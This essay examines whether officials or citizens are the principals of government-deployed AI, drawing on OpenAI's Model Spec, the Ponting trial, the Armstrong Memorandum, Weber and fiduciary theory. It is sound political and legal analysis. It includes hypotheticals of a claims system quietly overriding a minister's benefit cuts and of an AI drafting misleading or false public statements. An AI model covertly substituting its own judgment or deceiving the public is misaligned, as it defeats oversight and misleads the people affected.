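# Whether citizens or officials are the principals of government-deployed AI

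## Who directs a government AI system, and what candor means

Government-deployed AI is artificial intelligence that ministries, agencies and armed forces use in their own work. These systems are mostly large language models, general-purpose programs that read and write text and can operate other software. Officials use them to summarize files, brief ministers, draft press statements and search records, and some agencies let the public question one directly. Armed forces use them too. Anthropic's model Claude reportedly played a part in the US raid on Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela and helped with targeting in the fighting with Iran, according to *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, a list of proposals from the research organization Forethought.

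People disagree about whom a government AI system should act for. Some say it should serve the officials who direct it, much as civil servants in many countries owe their duty to the minister of the day. Others say it should serve the citizens in whose name the state acts. A third view is that it should serve officials only within limits set by law, a design its proponents call law-following AI. The choice matters most when officials and citizens want different things from the system. For example, a minister may get frank advice from it and then have it draft a misleading statement. Technical work on alignment aims to make AI systems do what their principals intend, but it doesn't settle who those principals should be. Forethought points out that an AI could be perfectly aligned with a principal who is staging a coup, and the result would still be catastrophic.

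### Three senses of "principal"

A principal is the person or body on whose behalf an agent, human or AI, acts. The word can mean the one who instructs the agent, the one who should benefit from the work, or the one to whom the agent must answer. Someone who hires a lawyer to sell her house is a principal in all three senses, because she gives the instructions, the sale is for her benefit, and she can demand an explanation or find another lawyer. When a trustee manages a small child's inheritance, the child is a principal only in the second sense, because the child instructs nobody and a court checks the trustee's work.

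Government looks more like the trustee's case than the lawyer's. When an official in a tax office tells a system to draft a letter, the work should benefit the public, and ministers, auditors, judges and, much less directly, voters can demand an account of it. So "citizens are the principals" can be true if it means that the state exists for its citizens' benefit, but false if it means that any one citizen has the right to instruct a ministry's software. People often confuse these two meanings when they argue about the question. The fact that an official types the instructions also doesn't show that the work is for the official's benefit.

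### From voters down to software

Kaare Strøm's *Delegation and Accountability in Parliamentary Democracies* (2000) sets out political scientists' standard account of how officials come to hold the instructing role. It describes a chain of delegation. Voters choose representatives, who choose a prime minister and cabinet and can remove them. The prime minister divides the work among ministers, who head departments and hand most of it to civil servants. Everyone in the chain answers to whoever delegated power to them, from civil servants, who answer to ministers, up to representatives, who answer to voters at elections. In a presidential system, voters elect the president and the legislature separately, and an agency has to answer to both. An AI system that drafts a department's letters sits one link below the civil servant.

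At every link, the agent knows things that the principal does not, and may want different things. Strøm lists four remedies. A principal can write the terms of the job carefully, choose the agent carefully, demand reports, or let another institution check the agent's decisions. The first two work before the principal delegates power, and the others work afterwards. Voters are furthest from the daily work and have the weakest version of each remedy, so they depend heavily on reports from the people they are supposed to judge.

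Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, which is any body to which the actor owes an explanation, such as a parliamentary committee, a court or an audit office. The actor explains and justifies what it did, the forum asks questions, and then the forum passes judgment and the actor may face consequences. If the explanation leaves out something important, the forum questions and judges on bad information, or never does so at all. The press and the public can question and judge at any time, but between elections they can seldom impose consequences.

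A language model cannot lose its job or stand trial, so the actor in Bovens's sense remains the official or the agency. The system matters at the first step because it may hold the best record of what officials knew and asked for. But that record can be hard to reach. Forethought notes that government contracts often require zero data retention, so the AI company keeps no copy of what officials typed or what the model answered, and that legislatures often lack the access and capacity to check for themselves.

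### How a deployed model ranks its instructions

The chain of delegation describes offices, but a model in use also follows an order of command that its developer wrote, and the two do not match. OpenAI publishes its version as the Model Spec, a description of how its GPT models should behave. The company announced the current text, the eighth version since 2024, on October 29, 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The text sorts every rule and instruction into five levels of authority, which 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report, lists in order. The last column of the table below applies the levels to a ministry.

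| Level | Where it comes from | Who can set it aside | Who that is in a ministry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The Model Spec itself | Nobody in a conversation | OpenAI |
| System | OpenAI, varying by product or the user's age | OpenAI only | OpenAI |
| Developer | Whoever builds the application | The developer | The ministry's technical staff or a contractor |
| User | Whoever types the request, plus some defaults | The user, by saying so | An official, or a resident using a public help page |
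| Guideline | Weak defaults | Anyone above, even by context alone | The same people |

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) relays the company's own summary, in which OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work subject to both.

The table has no row for the public. A citizen appears in it only if she becomes a user, and the ministry's developer instructions then take precedence over hers. The ministry itself ranks below a private company that no voter chose. If an official pastes a citizen's letter of complaint into a conversation, the letter carries no authority. Under an earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a model may use quoted text, web pages and the output of other programs as information, but must not follow instructions in them unless someone higher in the hierarchy has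 said that it should. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with its predecessor and found the hierarchy fundamentally unchanged.

The highest-ranking rules, those at root level, do protect citizens. They stress applicable law and the exposure of private personal information, and OpenAI's published red lines, which the October revision did not change, rule out using its models for persecution or mass surveillance. The new text also includes a value called acting with care, which covers people who appear in the work or rely on its results. According to 日本時事新聞, a model needs explicit and specific permission before it causes side effects on others that go beyond ordinary social norms. But this provision is at user level, where the person using the model decides, so the model considers an affected citizen's interests without taking instructions from her.

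OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal, not one it wants models to pursue by themselves. If OpenAI trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on its view of the social good, it would be settling moral questions for everyone. For the same reason, the 2025 text barred models from enforcing law or morality, including by whistleblowing. The October 2026 text adds a root rule that models must cooperate with authorized people who monitor, correct or stop them, must not hide or falsify relevant information in doing so, and should raise disagreements through legitimate channels where those exist. This is a strong duty of candor, but it concerns oversight of the AI, not of the government that uses it.

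The argument against a model with its own politics is good, but it does not show that officials should hold all the remaining power to instruct the model. Part of OpenAI's case for giving developers so much of that power fits government badly. In the 2025 text, OpenAI said it trusted the market to discipline developers who restrict their users too tightly, since they would lose out to competitors. A resident who dislikes how her water ministry has set up its help page cannot switch to another ministry.

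### Honesty, candor, withholding and deception

Suppose that a transport department's system has read a report of cracks in a bridge.

- **Honesty** means not stating falsehoods and not creating false beliefs by other means. An official asks whether engineers inspected the bridge this year, and the system correctly answers that they did.
- **Candor** means supplying relevant truths, on request or unasked. The system adds that the engineers found cracks.
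- **Withholding** means not supplying a truth, without creating a false belief about it. A reporter asks what the engineers found, and the system replies that it cannot discuss the report.
- **Deception** means creating a false belief. The system tells the reporter that the bridge "has passed every inspection we have published", knowing that the department never published the bad one. Every word is true. A flat lie ("they found nothing") is only the plainest form.

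An agent can be honest without being candid, and most professional secrecy depends on this distinction. The hard cases are those in which silence misleads. If a department normally announces bad inspection results, people will take no announcement as good news, so withholding a bad result deceives them. Whether silence is deceptive depends on what the audience had reason to expect, which depends on the institution's practices as much as on its words.

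OpenAI drew the boundary slightly differently. In its 2025 text, OpenAI told models by default not to mislead users, developers or third parties, and it counted deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding as lying. The rule appears broad because third parties include the public, but it was a user-level rule that an explicit instruction could override. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer tells a bot named Fred to conceal which model it runs on. When a user asks, the approved reply is that Fred is not sure. OpenAI added that such use might break its usage policies, which apply to customers and which it enforces separately from the model's behavior.

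By March 2026, OpenAI was defending this arrangement by arguing that requiring an explicit instruction keeps any departure from truthfulness "transparent and legible". The departure is legible to the person who gives the instruction, who in ordinary use is often also the reader, as when a novelist asks for invented statistics. But when a press officer gives the instruction and a town's residents read the result, only the press officer can see the departure. The October 2026 revision keeps honesty and transparency among its five values, and Newsroom America describes them as truthfulness about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the rules remain defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection. OpenAI also concedes that its models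 do not yet fully follow the document.

The 2025 text also ranks a model's options when a higher rule forbids it to reveal something. OpenAI preferred a good answer, then a refusal, then a lie of omission, then an outright lie, and put revealing the secret last. The company had in mind hidden instructions and dangerous technical knowledge, and it allowed no lies to protect material that was only implicitly confidential. But a state has far more papers marked confidential than a software firm, and a ministry that copied the ranking into its own system would be deciding how candid that system is with the public without any debate.

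### What US rules require

In July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which directs US agency heads to buy only language models that meet two principles. The "truth-seeking" principle requires a model to answer prompts for facts or analysis truthfully, put accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. The "ideological neutrality" principle requires a model to be a nonpartisan tool and bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgments into its output unless the user prompts for them or can readily see them.

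The Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees agency spending and purchasing, turned the order into purchasing rules in memorandum M-26-04 of December 2025. Agencies must write the two principles into their contracts for language models. They must also obtain basic documents from the vendor, including an acceptable use policy, a technical summary of the model and guidance for end users. End users must have a way to report outputs that breach the principles.

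Neither document requires honesty toward anyone except the user. The duty applies to answers to "user prompts", so it covers an official who asks for a briefing and, read plainly, a citizen who types a question into an agency's public chatbot. It does not cover a citizen who reads a press release that an official produced with the same model. The neutrality principle even allows partisan content in that press release if the official, as the user, asks for it. The order also lets the budget office make exceptions for national security systems, and like most executive orders it creates no right that the public can enforce in court. Forethought calls the two requirements "great" and would like Congress to refine them and put them into statute. As they stand, they usefully protect the government from its suppliers, but they leave the government's own use of the model on the public to other law.

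### The water case

In a hypothetical case, a ministry runs an AI system that has access to its internal files. The system has read a laboratory finding in those files, unpublished but not classified, that one town's tap water is contaminated. Over the next few days, it receives five requests.

1. The minister's office asks it to brief the minister on the town's water supply.
2. A press officer asks it to draft a public statement on the supply that omits the finding.
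3. The press officer asks it to draft a statement denying that the ministry has found any contamination.
4. A resident asks it, through the ministry's public help page, whether her water is safe to drink.
5. An official asks it for a list of the residents who have complained about the water.

The resident using the help page is the only citizen among the users, and the ministry, as developer, may already have given the system instructions that take priority over her question.

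## The view that officials are the principals

People who hold this view usually accept that citizens are principals in the sense that government should benefit them, but they consider officials the principals in the other two senses. On this view, ministers should give the instructions, and civil servants and their software should answer to ministers, who answer to the legislature and the voters. A government AI system should therefore give the minister every relevant fact it holds and disclose nothing to anyone else unless the minister agrees. The head of the British civil service wrote this doctrine down for human officials in 1985, two weeks after a jury acquitted an official who had been prosecuted for a leak.

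### The Ponting trial

On May 2, 1982, during the Falklands War, a British submarine sank the Argentine cruiser General Belgrano, killing 323 people. Two days later the defence secretary, John Nott, told the House of Commons that the navy had first detected the ship on the day of the attack, but the submarine had sighted it a day earlier. Hansard, the official record of Parliament, records that Denzil Davies, an opposition spokesman, later accepted that Nott had made an honest mistake in the middle of a war. But the government repeated the wrong date in a policy paper that December and did not correct it until April 1984.

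Clive Ponting took over a division of the Ministry of Defence in March 1984, and drafting replies about the Belgrano was part of his job. He gave Michael Heseltine, the defence secretary, two possible replies to Davies, one with the true date and one that kept to the existing line. Ponting wrote that there was no operational or intelligence reason to hide the date, so the choice was "essentially political". Heseltine chose the true date, and the prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, gave it to Davies on April 4.

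Tam Dalyell, a Labour MP who had campaigned about the sinking for two years, had meanwhile sent nine questions of his own. Ponting first advised Heseltine not to answer them, on security grounds. Two weeks later he advised answering them, because the answers were not classified. Heseltine followed the first advice. On April 24 Ponting wrote to Dalyell anonymously and suggested questions for him to ask in Parliament. In May he also warned ministers that he did not think they could maintain their position, according to The Guardian, and Heseltine again disagreed.

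In July Ponting sent Dalyell two documents, and *All out war* (Campbell and Rentoul, 1984) printed them in the *New Statesman* a month later. One was the first page of a reply to Dalyell that Heseltine never sent. It showed that the Belgrano had reversed course eleven hours before the submarine sank it. The other was a minute in which Ponting's colleague Michael Legge advised ministers not to give the Commons Foreign Affairs Committee a full list of changes to the rules of engagement, which tell forces when they may attack. Legge's first reason was that the rules were secret, and his last was that a full list "would provide more information than Ministers have been prepared to reveal so far".

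The attorney general approved Ponting's prosecution under section 2 of the Official Secrets Act 1911, which made almost any unauthorized disclosure by an official a crime. The section had one exception, for an official who gave information to a person whom it was his duty, in the interests of the state, to tell. Ponting argued that he had such a duty toward an MP whom ministers were misleading. The judge, Anthony McCowan, told the jury that Ponting's duty was to keep the documents confidential and that the interests of the state were the same as the policy of the government of the day, according to Jonathan Aitken's report that week in *Houdini Ponting*. The Independent later described the direction in much the same way. Aitken, a Conservative MP who had once been charged under the same act, thought the odds against an acquittal were at least 50 to 1, but the jury acquitted Ponting on February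 11, 1985.

Jurors give no reasons, so the verdict does not settle whom a civil servant serves. Aitken thought they had rejected a discredited law more than they had approved of the leak. In the House of Lords the next day, Lord Wigoder, a barrister who had worked on other section 2 cases, said he would have expected exactly that direction and doubted that an appeal court would have faulted it (Hansard, 1985). He also said that a conviction would have offended many people's sense of justice. Lord Elwyn-Jones, a former attorney general, pointed out that the prosecution had conceded the leak involved no security matters. According to a minister (Hansard, 1985), the Foreign Affairs Committee concluded that July that the government had authorized the attack for legitimate military reasons. The case is a fairly clean test of candor because the dispute was over what ministers had told Parliament,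 and the leak neither endangered troops nor exposed a crime. In 1989 Parliament replaced section 2 and left out the exception that Ponting had relied on.

### The Armstrong Memorandum and its revisions

Robert Armstrong, the head of the Home Civil Service, issued a note of guidance on February 26, fifteen days after the verdict. Thatcher published it the same day in Hansard (1985). Armstrong wrote that civil servants serve the Crown, which for all practical purposes means the government of the day. In his account, the service has "no constitutional personality or responsibility" apart from that government, and each civil servant's duty is first and foremost to the minister in charge of the department.

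Armstrong said civil servants must give the minister all the information they have that may bear on a decision, and honest advice whether or not the minister will like it. They breach their duty if they deliberately withhold relevant information, or if they obstruct or delay a decision because they disagree with it. Once the minister has decided, they must carry out the decision with "precisely the same energy and good will" as if they agreed. Ministers alone decide what Parliament, the press and individual members of the public may learn. Nobody should require a civil servant to break the law, but one with a fundamental objection of conscience can only take it to superiors and, if that fails, obey or resign. An official who resigns must still keep the matter secret.

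In the previous section's terms, Armstrong's civil servant owes the minister candor. In 1985 Armstrong did not mention any duty of ministers to be honest with the public. He included one in a revision of December 1987, after comments from two Commons committees and the civil service unions. The revised text, in Hansard (1987), opens with ministers' duties, which include giving Parliament and the public as full information as possible and not deceiving or misleading them. Under the revision, a civil servant who thinks an order improper or unethical, though not unlawful, should report it to a senior officer. One who objected on grounds of conscience could now appeal to the head of the service. In another answer in Hansard (1987), Thatcher told Dalyell that the appeal was the only change of substance and that the rest was clarification. If she was right, ministers already had a duty not to mislead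 the public when Legge wrote his minute.

Armstrong's successor said in the Home Civil Service's *The Armstrong Memorandum* (1996) that the constitutional principles had not changed. He moved appeals to the Civil Service Commissioners, who are independent of ministers, and told civil servants to report evidence of criminal or unlawful activity to the appropriate authorities. A code adopted that January (Civil Service, 1996) had already replaced the memorandum as the working rulebook, but the Cabinet Office still called the memorandum a valuable statement of constitutional principle. Some forty years after the trial, Civil Service World's *From the editor* described Armstrong's position as the foundation of the current code but added that much of the public thinks differently.

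### Weber on orders the official thinks wrong

The German sociologist Max Weber defended this kind of obedience on moral grounds in his 1919 lecture *Politics as a Vocation*. He said that a civil servant's honor lies in carrying out an order conscientiously, "exactly as if the order agreed with his own conviction". The official may object first, but complies if the superior insists. Weber thought that the whole apparatus would fall to pieces without this self-denial. A political leader's honor, by contrast, lies in taking exclusive personal responsibility for what he does, which he cannot hand to anyone else.

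The minister's responsibility and the civil servant's obedience depend on each other. A minister cannot easily take responsibility for a decision that subordinates have quietly changed, and a civil servant can in good conscience carry out a decision he thinks wrong because someone else will answer for it. Weber blamed much of Germany's misgovernment on officials of high moral standing who rose to leading positions and became irresponsible politicians. He would see an AI system with good intentions and no constituents as another such official.

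Weber also limited what civil servants should do, which people who cite him on obedience tend to leave out. He thought their work was impartial administration. He saw politics as a fight conducted in speech and print, and considered weighing the effect of words on the public a job for a lawyer or politician and "not at all" for a civil servant. Armstrong was more permissive, and counted presenting government policy among the proper duties of some civil servants. A system that drafts a ministry's press statements is therefore doing work that Armstrong would allow some civil servants to do but Weber would not.

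### The mandate argument

Put as an argument about AI, the view runs as follows.

1. Only elected officials have a mandate, that is, authority that voters have given them to decide what the state does.
2. Voters can hold those officials responsible only if their subordinates do not pursue aims of their own.
3. An AI system with its own idea of the public interest has no mandate to act on it.
4. So a government AI system should be candid with those above it and leave disclosure to those who answer to voters.

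The first premise is true, but it covers less than it seems to. Voters choose between whole parties and programs, and nobody in the water case voted on what to do about one town's supply. The mandate also belongs to the minister, and a press officer who types instructions into the ministry's system has no mandate, only authority delegated by the minister. OpenAI's hierarchy does not distinguish between the two, because its user level includes anyone who types. A ministry that accepted the mandate argument would have to configure its system so that no press officer could use it to keep information from the minister.

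To see why the second premise matters, suppose a minister orders cuts to a benefit, and the system that processes claims quietly approves the borderline ones because it rates the cuts as cruel. At the next election, voters would judge the minister on a policy that was never fully carried out. If every department ran the same model, it would skew policy in the same direction across the government, which no single civil servant could do.

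Disclosure differs from sabotage, though, because it adds to what voters know. Heseltine disputed this distinction in the Commons debate a week after the verdict. He argued that the opposition's principles would allow a trusted civil servant to draft questions anonymously for an opposition MP and then brief the minister on how to answer them. His argument has some merit, because a leaker picks the facts, the moment and the recipient, and Ponting first wrote to Dalyell after he had lost an argument inside the ministry. Heseltine also complained that Ponting had seen Legge's draft for ten days and never objected to it. Aitken noted that Ponting could have appealed to the permanent secretary and then to the cabinet secretary, and a writer in The Spectator (1985) asked why he had not told Heseltine of his intention and then taken the papers openly to the committee's chairman.

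These arguments are reasons against selective leaking by subordinates, but they don't give a subordinate a reason to help with a deception. If an AI system openly refuses to write a false statement, the minister can still write it himself, and it will be clear who is responsible.

OpenAI's October 2026 Model Spec contains a more general form of the third premise, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes. According to the Spec, a model that follows instructions only literally, or works for immediate approval, is least useful in situations its users did not foresee. But a model that decides for itself what people "really" want, or what choices a future society ought to make, substitutes its judgment for theirs, which risks paternalism or worse. The model should instead point out overlooked consequences and help people reflect. For example, it may suggest that a user will regret sending an angry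 email, but it should not treat its guess about what the user would eventually decide as the user's decision. Mowshowitz takes this to mean that the AI should warn people when they are being foolish and then let them go ahead. The same approach applies to instructions from developers and from OpenAI.

This is close to Weber's official, who objects and then complies. The passage is also right about the danger. Neither a model nor the people who trained it have constituents, so a model that released documents whenever it judged that citizens would want them would be governing without anyone's consent. But the passage concerns a model that substitutes its own judgment about what people want. If a laboratory has found that a town's water is not clean, a model can refuse to tell residents that it is, based only on that finding and a rule against lying, without any theory of the public interest.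 The residents also have decisions to make, and a false statement takes those decisions away from them as surely as paternalism would.

The conclusion combines candor toward the minister with silence toward everyone else, and these two duties need separate support. The case for candor is very strong. Weber observed that specialist division heads knew far more than their ministers and so had more power in routine matters, and an AI system that has read every file in the building will widen that gap. There are also practical arguments for silence. Heseltine pointed out that a harmless answer can set a precedent for further questions that eventually reach something secret, so whoever decides on disclosure needs to see the whole series. He and others also worried that civil servants would stop giving frank advice if they expected to read it in the papers. Both arguments support having someone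 control disclosure, but they support giving that control to the minister only if he can be trusted with facts about his own failures.

### When the minister controls the evidence

The main objection is that the mandate argument relies on voters to punish ministers who govern badly, but voters judge a minister largely by information that the minister releases. If every subordinate is candid with their superiors but silent in public, the person with the most to lose from a damaging fact decides whether the public learns it. In the Belgrano affair, the wrong date went uncorrected for 23 months, and Britain held a general election during that time, in June 1983. The date of a sighting probably changed few votes, but the same people would have decided whether to release a fact that could have changed many.

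*Weber Official Secrets and Bureaucratic Warfare* (Harper's, 2009) summarizes Weber's own complaint that German officials mostly invoked secrecy to hide foolish, corrupt or even criminal conduct, and that this let them escape democratic checks and kept mistakes from being corrected. His remedy was a parliament with committees and a right of inquiry, and he did not ask civil servants to leak.

Defenders of the officials' view reply that voters do not depend on the minister alone, because legislatures, auditors, courts and the press also uncover and report facts. The Belgrano affair partly supports them. Thatcher corrected the date on April 4, 1984, almost three weeks before Ponting's first anonymous letter. The correction resulted from Davies's letter for the opposition, Dalyell's persistence, a new book on the sinking, and a minister who asked for a full account and acted on it. Armstrong's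 doctrine even allows some officials to answer directly to Parliament. In 1987 he noted that when a department's permanent head appears before the Committee of Public Accounts, he speaks under his own duties as accounting officer, the official who answers for how the department spends its money.

But the reply fails when the outside body does not know there is anything to ask about. As late as February 21, 1984, Thatcher told Dalyell in the Commons that "all the facts are there". Dalyell already had reason to doubt her, because the submarine's captain had described in print following the Belgrano for at least 30 hours. In the water case, nobody outside the ministry has a similar clue.

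It also fails when the body has to get its answer from the person it is examining. The Foreign Affairs Committee asked for all the changes to the rules of engagement and received a general narrative. Heseltine said that the narrative was never presented as complete, and that the committee could have asked again and received the full list in confidence, as it eventually did. But a committee cannot easily tell how much a narrative leaves out. This committee also showed little interest in finding out. Campbell and Rentoul report that when Dalyell gave it the leaked papers, it sent them back to the ministry. Under the 1987 text, civil servants give evidence on policy to such committees subject to the minister's instructions. An AI system that drafted that evidence under the same rule would make the narrative smoother and its gaps harder to spot.

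Penalties are another weakness. Under later British rules, reproduced in Discover Leveson, an archive of a public inquiry into the press, ministers who knowingly mislead Parliament are expected to offer their resignation to the prime minister, who may have approved the misleading answer. A committee may also need a year to establish what a ministry knew, which is soon enough to assign blame for a military decision but too late to stop people from drinking contaminated water.

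Those who hold this view can fix some of these problems while keeping the premise about mandates. They can say that a system may withhold information from outsiders but must give a true and complete answer to any body with a legal right to the facts, such as an auditor, whatever the press office prefers. Britain has been moving in this direction with its human officials. According to a Civil Service World editorial, an employment tribunal ruled that the Foreign Office had unfairly dismissed Josie Stewart, who gave the BBC information about the 2021 withdrawal from Afghanistan. The tribunal found it reasonable for her to think that disclosing at least some of the information was in the public interest. The editorial also expected a bill, known as the Hillsborough Law, that would require public bodies and civil servants to be truthful and to cooperate actively with inquiries. Enough exceptions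 of this kind, however, would contradict Armstrong's central claim that the minister has the last word on disclosure.

### Priorities fixed before anyone votes

Michael Santoro, a professor of management, raises a different difficulty for the mandate argument, which assumes that ministers decide, the system carries out the decision, and voters judge the result. In *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?* (2026), he argues that with many systems the important decisions come earlier, when designers choose what a system should optimize, which data it uses and how it trades one goal against another. Those choices are already in place by the time residents see an outcome and complain to the politicians they elected, and an official who approves each output may never have seen them.

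Santoro illustrates this with an invented city that buys one platform to run its traffic, energy, sanitation, policing and budget. The city lets the platform set its own intermediate goals. Investment drifts toward neighborhoods that already perform well, and police patrol more heavily where earlier patrols recorded more incidents, which leads to still more recorded incidents. The platform works as designed, but no single official can explain how it made the trade-offs. The example shows how responsibility could break down, but Santoro does not show that it has broken down this way in the real systems he cites as shaping public decisions, which include risk scores for child welfare screening in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania.

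If he is right, the system can be perfectly loyal and the minister may still not have decided anything. A contractor might have tuned the water ministry's public help page to reduce the number of worried callers. The page would then tend to reassure residents about contaminated water in every conversation, even though nobody had ordered it to, and the minister could truthfully say he never gave that instruction.

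The officials' view can accommodate this if its holders make the minister responsible for a system's priorities before it produces results. Santoro's own proposals point in that direction. He wants legislatures to set basic limits on what systems may optimize, agencies to turn those limits into rules for each use, and governments to require vendors to show how a system implements these limits and rules before signing a contract. A minister who has approved a system's priorities in public can answer for them at an election. This requires more openness than Armstrong asked for, because voters have to know the priorities before the results come in. Candor upward must also include more, since a system, or the people who run it, should tell the minister what it has been set to favor as well as what it has found in the files.

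### The water case

Of the five requests, the officials' view handles the minister's briefing best. The system should put the laboratory finding near the top, even if the minister's office asked only a general question about the town's supply. Aides sometimes prefer a minister not to know something, so that he can truthfully deny knowing it. Their preference carries no weight here, because withholding relevant facts from the minister is the offence Armstrong described most plainly.

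When the press officer asks for a public statement that omits the finding, the system should first warn that residents may read the statement as an all-clear, and check that the minister knows about the finding and has chosen to leave it out. The minister might have a decent reason, such as a second test due the next morning. If the omission still seems misleading, the system should raise the concern with senior officials, as civil servants should under the 1987 text. If they confirm the instruction, it should write the statement. Anyone who holds this view has to accept that result, even when the minister's reason is bad.

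The request for a denial divides the view's supporters. The 1985 text let civil servants refuse unlawful orders, but lying in a press release is often lawful, and an official who objected on grounds of conscience had to obey or resign. Software cannot resign, so a system given the same rule would have to obey. The 1987 text offers a better answer. Ministers have a duty not to deceive the public and a duty not to ask civil servants to do what they should not do, so the press officer is relying on an authority that the minister does not have. The system should refuse, report the request to the minister and the permanent head of the department, and tell no one outside the department. This refusal fits the mandate argument because it changes neither policy nor what is disclosed.

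The view is hardest to defend in the case of the resident who asks whether her water is safe. The system cannot tell her yes, for the same reason that it cannot write the denial. On this view it cannot tell her about the finding either, because a minister has not released it. It can say that it is unable to answer, suggest that she ask her doctor or the water company about precautions, and alert the minister's office at once that residents are asking. The arrangement works if the minister acts within the hour. Otherwise she keeps drinking the water, falls ill, and may vote against him in three years if she learns the cause. Anyone who holds a fiduciary theory, which starts from what the state owes the people in its care, will find this intolerable. Defenders of the mandate argument can reply only that the alternative is software that decides for itself when to overrule an elected government.

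An official who wants a list of residents who have complained may have a good use for it, such as sending them bottled water. The system should check what the list is for and whether the official's job covers it, since an official has only the authority that the minister or the law has given. But the minister himself may want the names to find out which of his critics are behind the complaints. He has the mandate, he answers to voters, and the system has withheld no information from him. The argument from mandates gives the system no grounds to refuse him, so it hands over the list unless a law forbids the request.

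## The view that citizens are the principals

On this view, the minister holds his power over the list of complainants on behalf of the people he governs, as a trustee holds a child's inheritance. So he may not use that power against his critics, just as the trustee may not spend the inheritance on himself. Citizens are then principals in two senses, because the system's work should benefit them and officials must answer to them for it. It is much less clear that citizens could also give the system its instructions.

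### Government as a trust

John Locke gave the idea its best-known form in *Two Treatises of Government*, written in the 1680s. *The Public Trust* (Endicott 2018) quotes him calling the legislature's power "a fiduciary power to act for certain ends". Locke also gave the executive some freedom to act where no law directs it, but only for the public good. If a ruler used that freedom for an interest separate from the public's, the people would be right to limit it. Locke held that the people should judge whether a ruler had broken the trust, since whoever hands over a power may decide whether the trustee has used it well. On this view, the people keep residual control over the power they entrust to officials, and officials owe them loyalty while they hold it.

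The legal scholars Evan Criddle and Evan Fox-Decent have built the fullest modern version of this view, which lawyers call public fiduciary theory. A fiduciary is someone entrusted with power over another's affairs who must use it for that person's benefit. Criddle and Fox-Decent (2016) argue in *Keeping the Promise of Public Fiduciary Theory* that it must always be possible to interpret a state's actions as taken on behalf of everyone subject to its power. This test also covers non-citizens. A foreign student who drinks the town's tap water is as subject to the ministry's power as any voter, so "citizens" is a slightly too narrow name for the people this view protects.

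Leib and Galoob, in *Fiduciary Political Theory*, quote three features that the Supreme Court of Canada used in 1987 to identify a fiduciary relationship. One party has discretion or power, it can unilaterally use that power to affect the other's interests, and the other is peculiarly at its mercy. The water ministry fits all three, because it decides what to test and what to publish, and residents cannot see most contaminants in their water. Leib and Galoob also see an advantage over social contract theories, which have to explain when anyone agreed to be governed. A fiduciary theorist can skip that question and look at how officials use their power.

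### What a private fiduciary must disclose

In private law, a fiduciary owes more than honesty. Under the Uniform Trust Code, a model statute that most US states have enacted, a trustee must keep the main beneficiaries reasonably informed and give them the material facts they need to protect their interests, even without being asked. In Delaware, the legal home of many large US companies, directors who ask shareholders to vote must disclose the material facts they hold. The state's supreme court went further in *Malone v. Brincat* (1998) and held that directors who knowingly give shareholders false information can breach their duty even when they aren't asking for a vote. A government that deceives the public between elections is in much the same position as those directors.

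The duty has limits. In *Re Londonderry's Settlement*, a case from the 1960s, the English Court of Appeal held that trustees need not give beneficiaries their reasons for dividing money among a family as they did, or show them the papers in which they discussed it. The beneficiaries could still see what the trust owned and what the trustees had done with it.

A state differs from a private trustee in several ways. A trustee can write privately to a few beneficiaries, but a ministry cannot inform a whole population without also informing hostile governments and the people it is investigating. Beneficiaries can ask a court to order accounts or remove the trustee, whereas citizens rely mostly on elections, legislatures and, in many countries, a legal right to request records. A state also keeps secrets about individual citizens, in addition to those it keeps on the public's behalf. If a tax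 office were as open with each citizen as a trustee is with a beneficiary, everyone could read their neighbors' returns. A state's duty of candor therefore has to be narrower than a trustee's, and the critics of public fiduciary theory doubt that the comparison works at all.

### Critics of the comparison

In *The False Promise of Fiduciary Government* (2014), which Leib and Galoob quote, the legal scholar Seth Davis objected that trust law defines a trustee's duties in terms of a discrete class of beneficiaries with discernible interests, and that public law has no real analogue. A trustee who invests for two children knows roughly what would be good for them, but a minister who must choose between a reservoir and a hospital cannot determine the answer from the public's interests, because people want different things.

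Leib and Galoob reply that this objection applies only to theories that model public officials closely on private fiduciaries. Their own test is whether an area of public law has the same structure as fiduciary law. In their account, a fiduciary must deliberate as well as behave in certain ways, act for the right reasons, and seek out and respond to new information about the beneficiary's interests. They find that judging fits this structure but international law does not. They leave open whether government by administrative agencies fits, since that depends on whether agencies really work in a culture of justifying their decisions.

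Criddle and Fox-Decent reject the requirement that a fiduciary act for the right reasons. Under that requirement, a ministry could hardly delegate its duty to software, since nobody can say with confidence what reasons a language model acts for, or whether it has any. They point out that under the economic theories of fiduciary law that dominate American scholarship on companies and trusts, a fiduciary's private thoughts are irrelevant, and all that matters is whether the beneficiary suffered from self-dealing or waste. They also cite Stephen Smith's observation that the law sometimes imposes fiduciary duties instantly between strangers, who have had no time to become loyal to each other. In public law, they argue, officials must be able to justify a decision publicly, and their personal motives don't matter.

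Their answer is better for AI, because an auditor does not have to settle what goes on inside the model to check whether a ministry can justify an output to the people it affects. The requirement to seek out information is still worth keeping, because a system that had read the laboratory finding but mentioned it only when asked the right question would be a poor fiduciary under any account of the role.

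Endicott objects more fundamentally, denying that the people in general are beneficiaries of a trust. He accepts that officials have fiduciary duties, but thinks they mostly owe them to the agencies they work for, as a curator owes it to the museum not to rent out its rooms for private profit. He also accepts that public bodies owe such duties to particular people in their care, such as patients and prisoners. But the beneficiaries of a trust own its property between them, and in English law they can agree to wind up the trust and divide the property. "The citizens of France cannot wind up France and distribute the property," he writes. If a police chief steals from the police, the victim is the force, and the people it protects have no claim to shares of what the courts recover. The police also have a duty to oppose would-be murderers, which would be odd if those people were their beneficiaries.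 Endicott would say only that officials must use public power for the public good, meaning the good of a community and not the private interests of a list of people.

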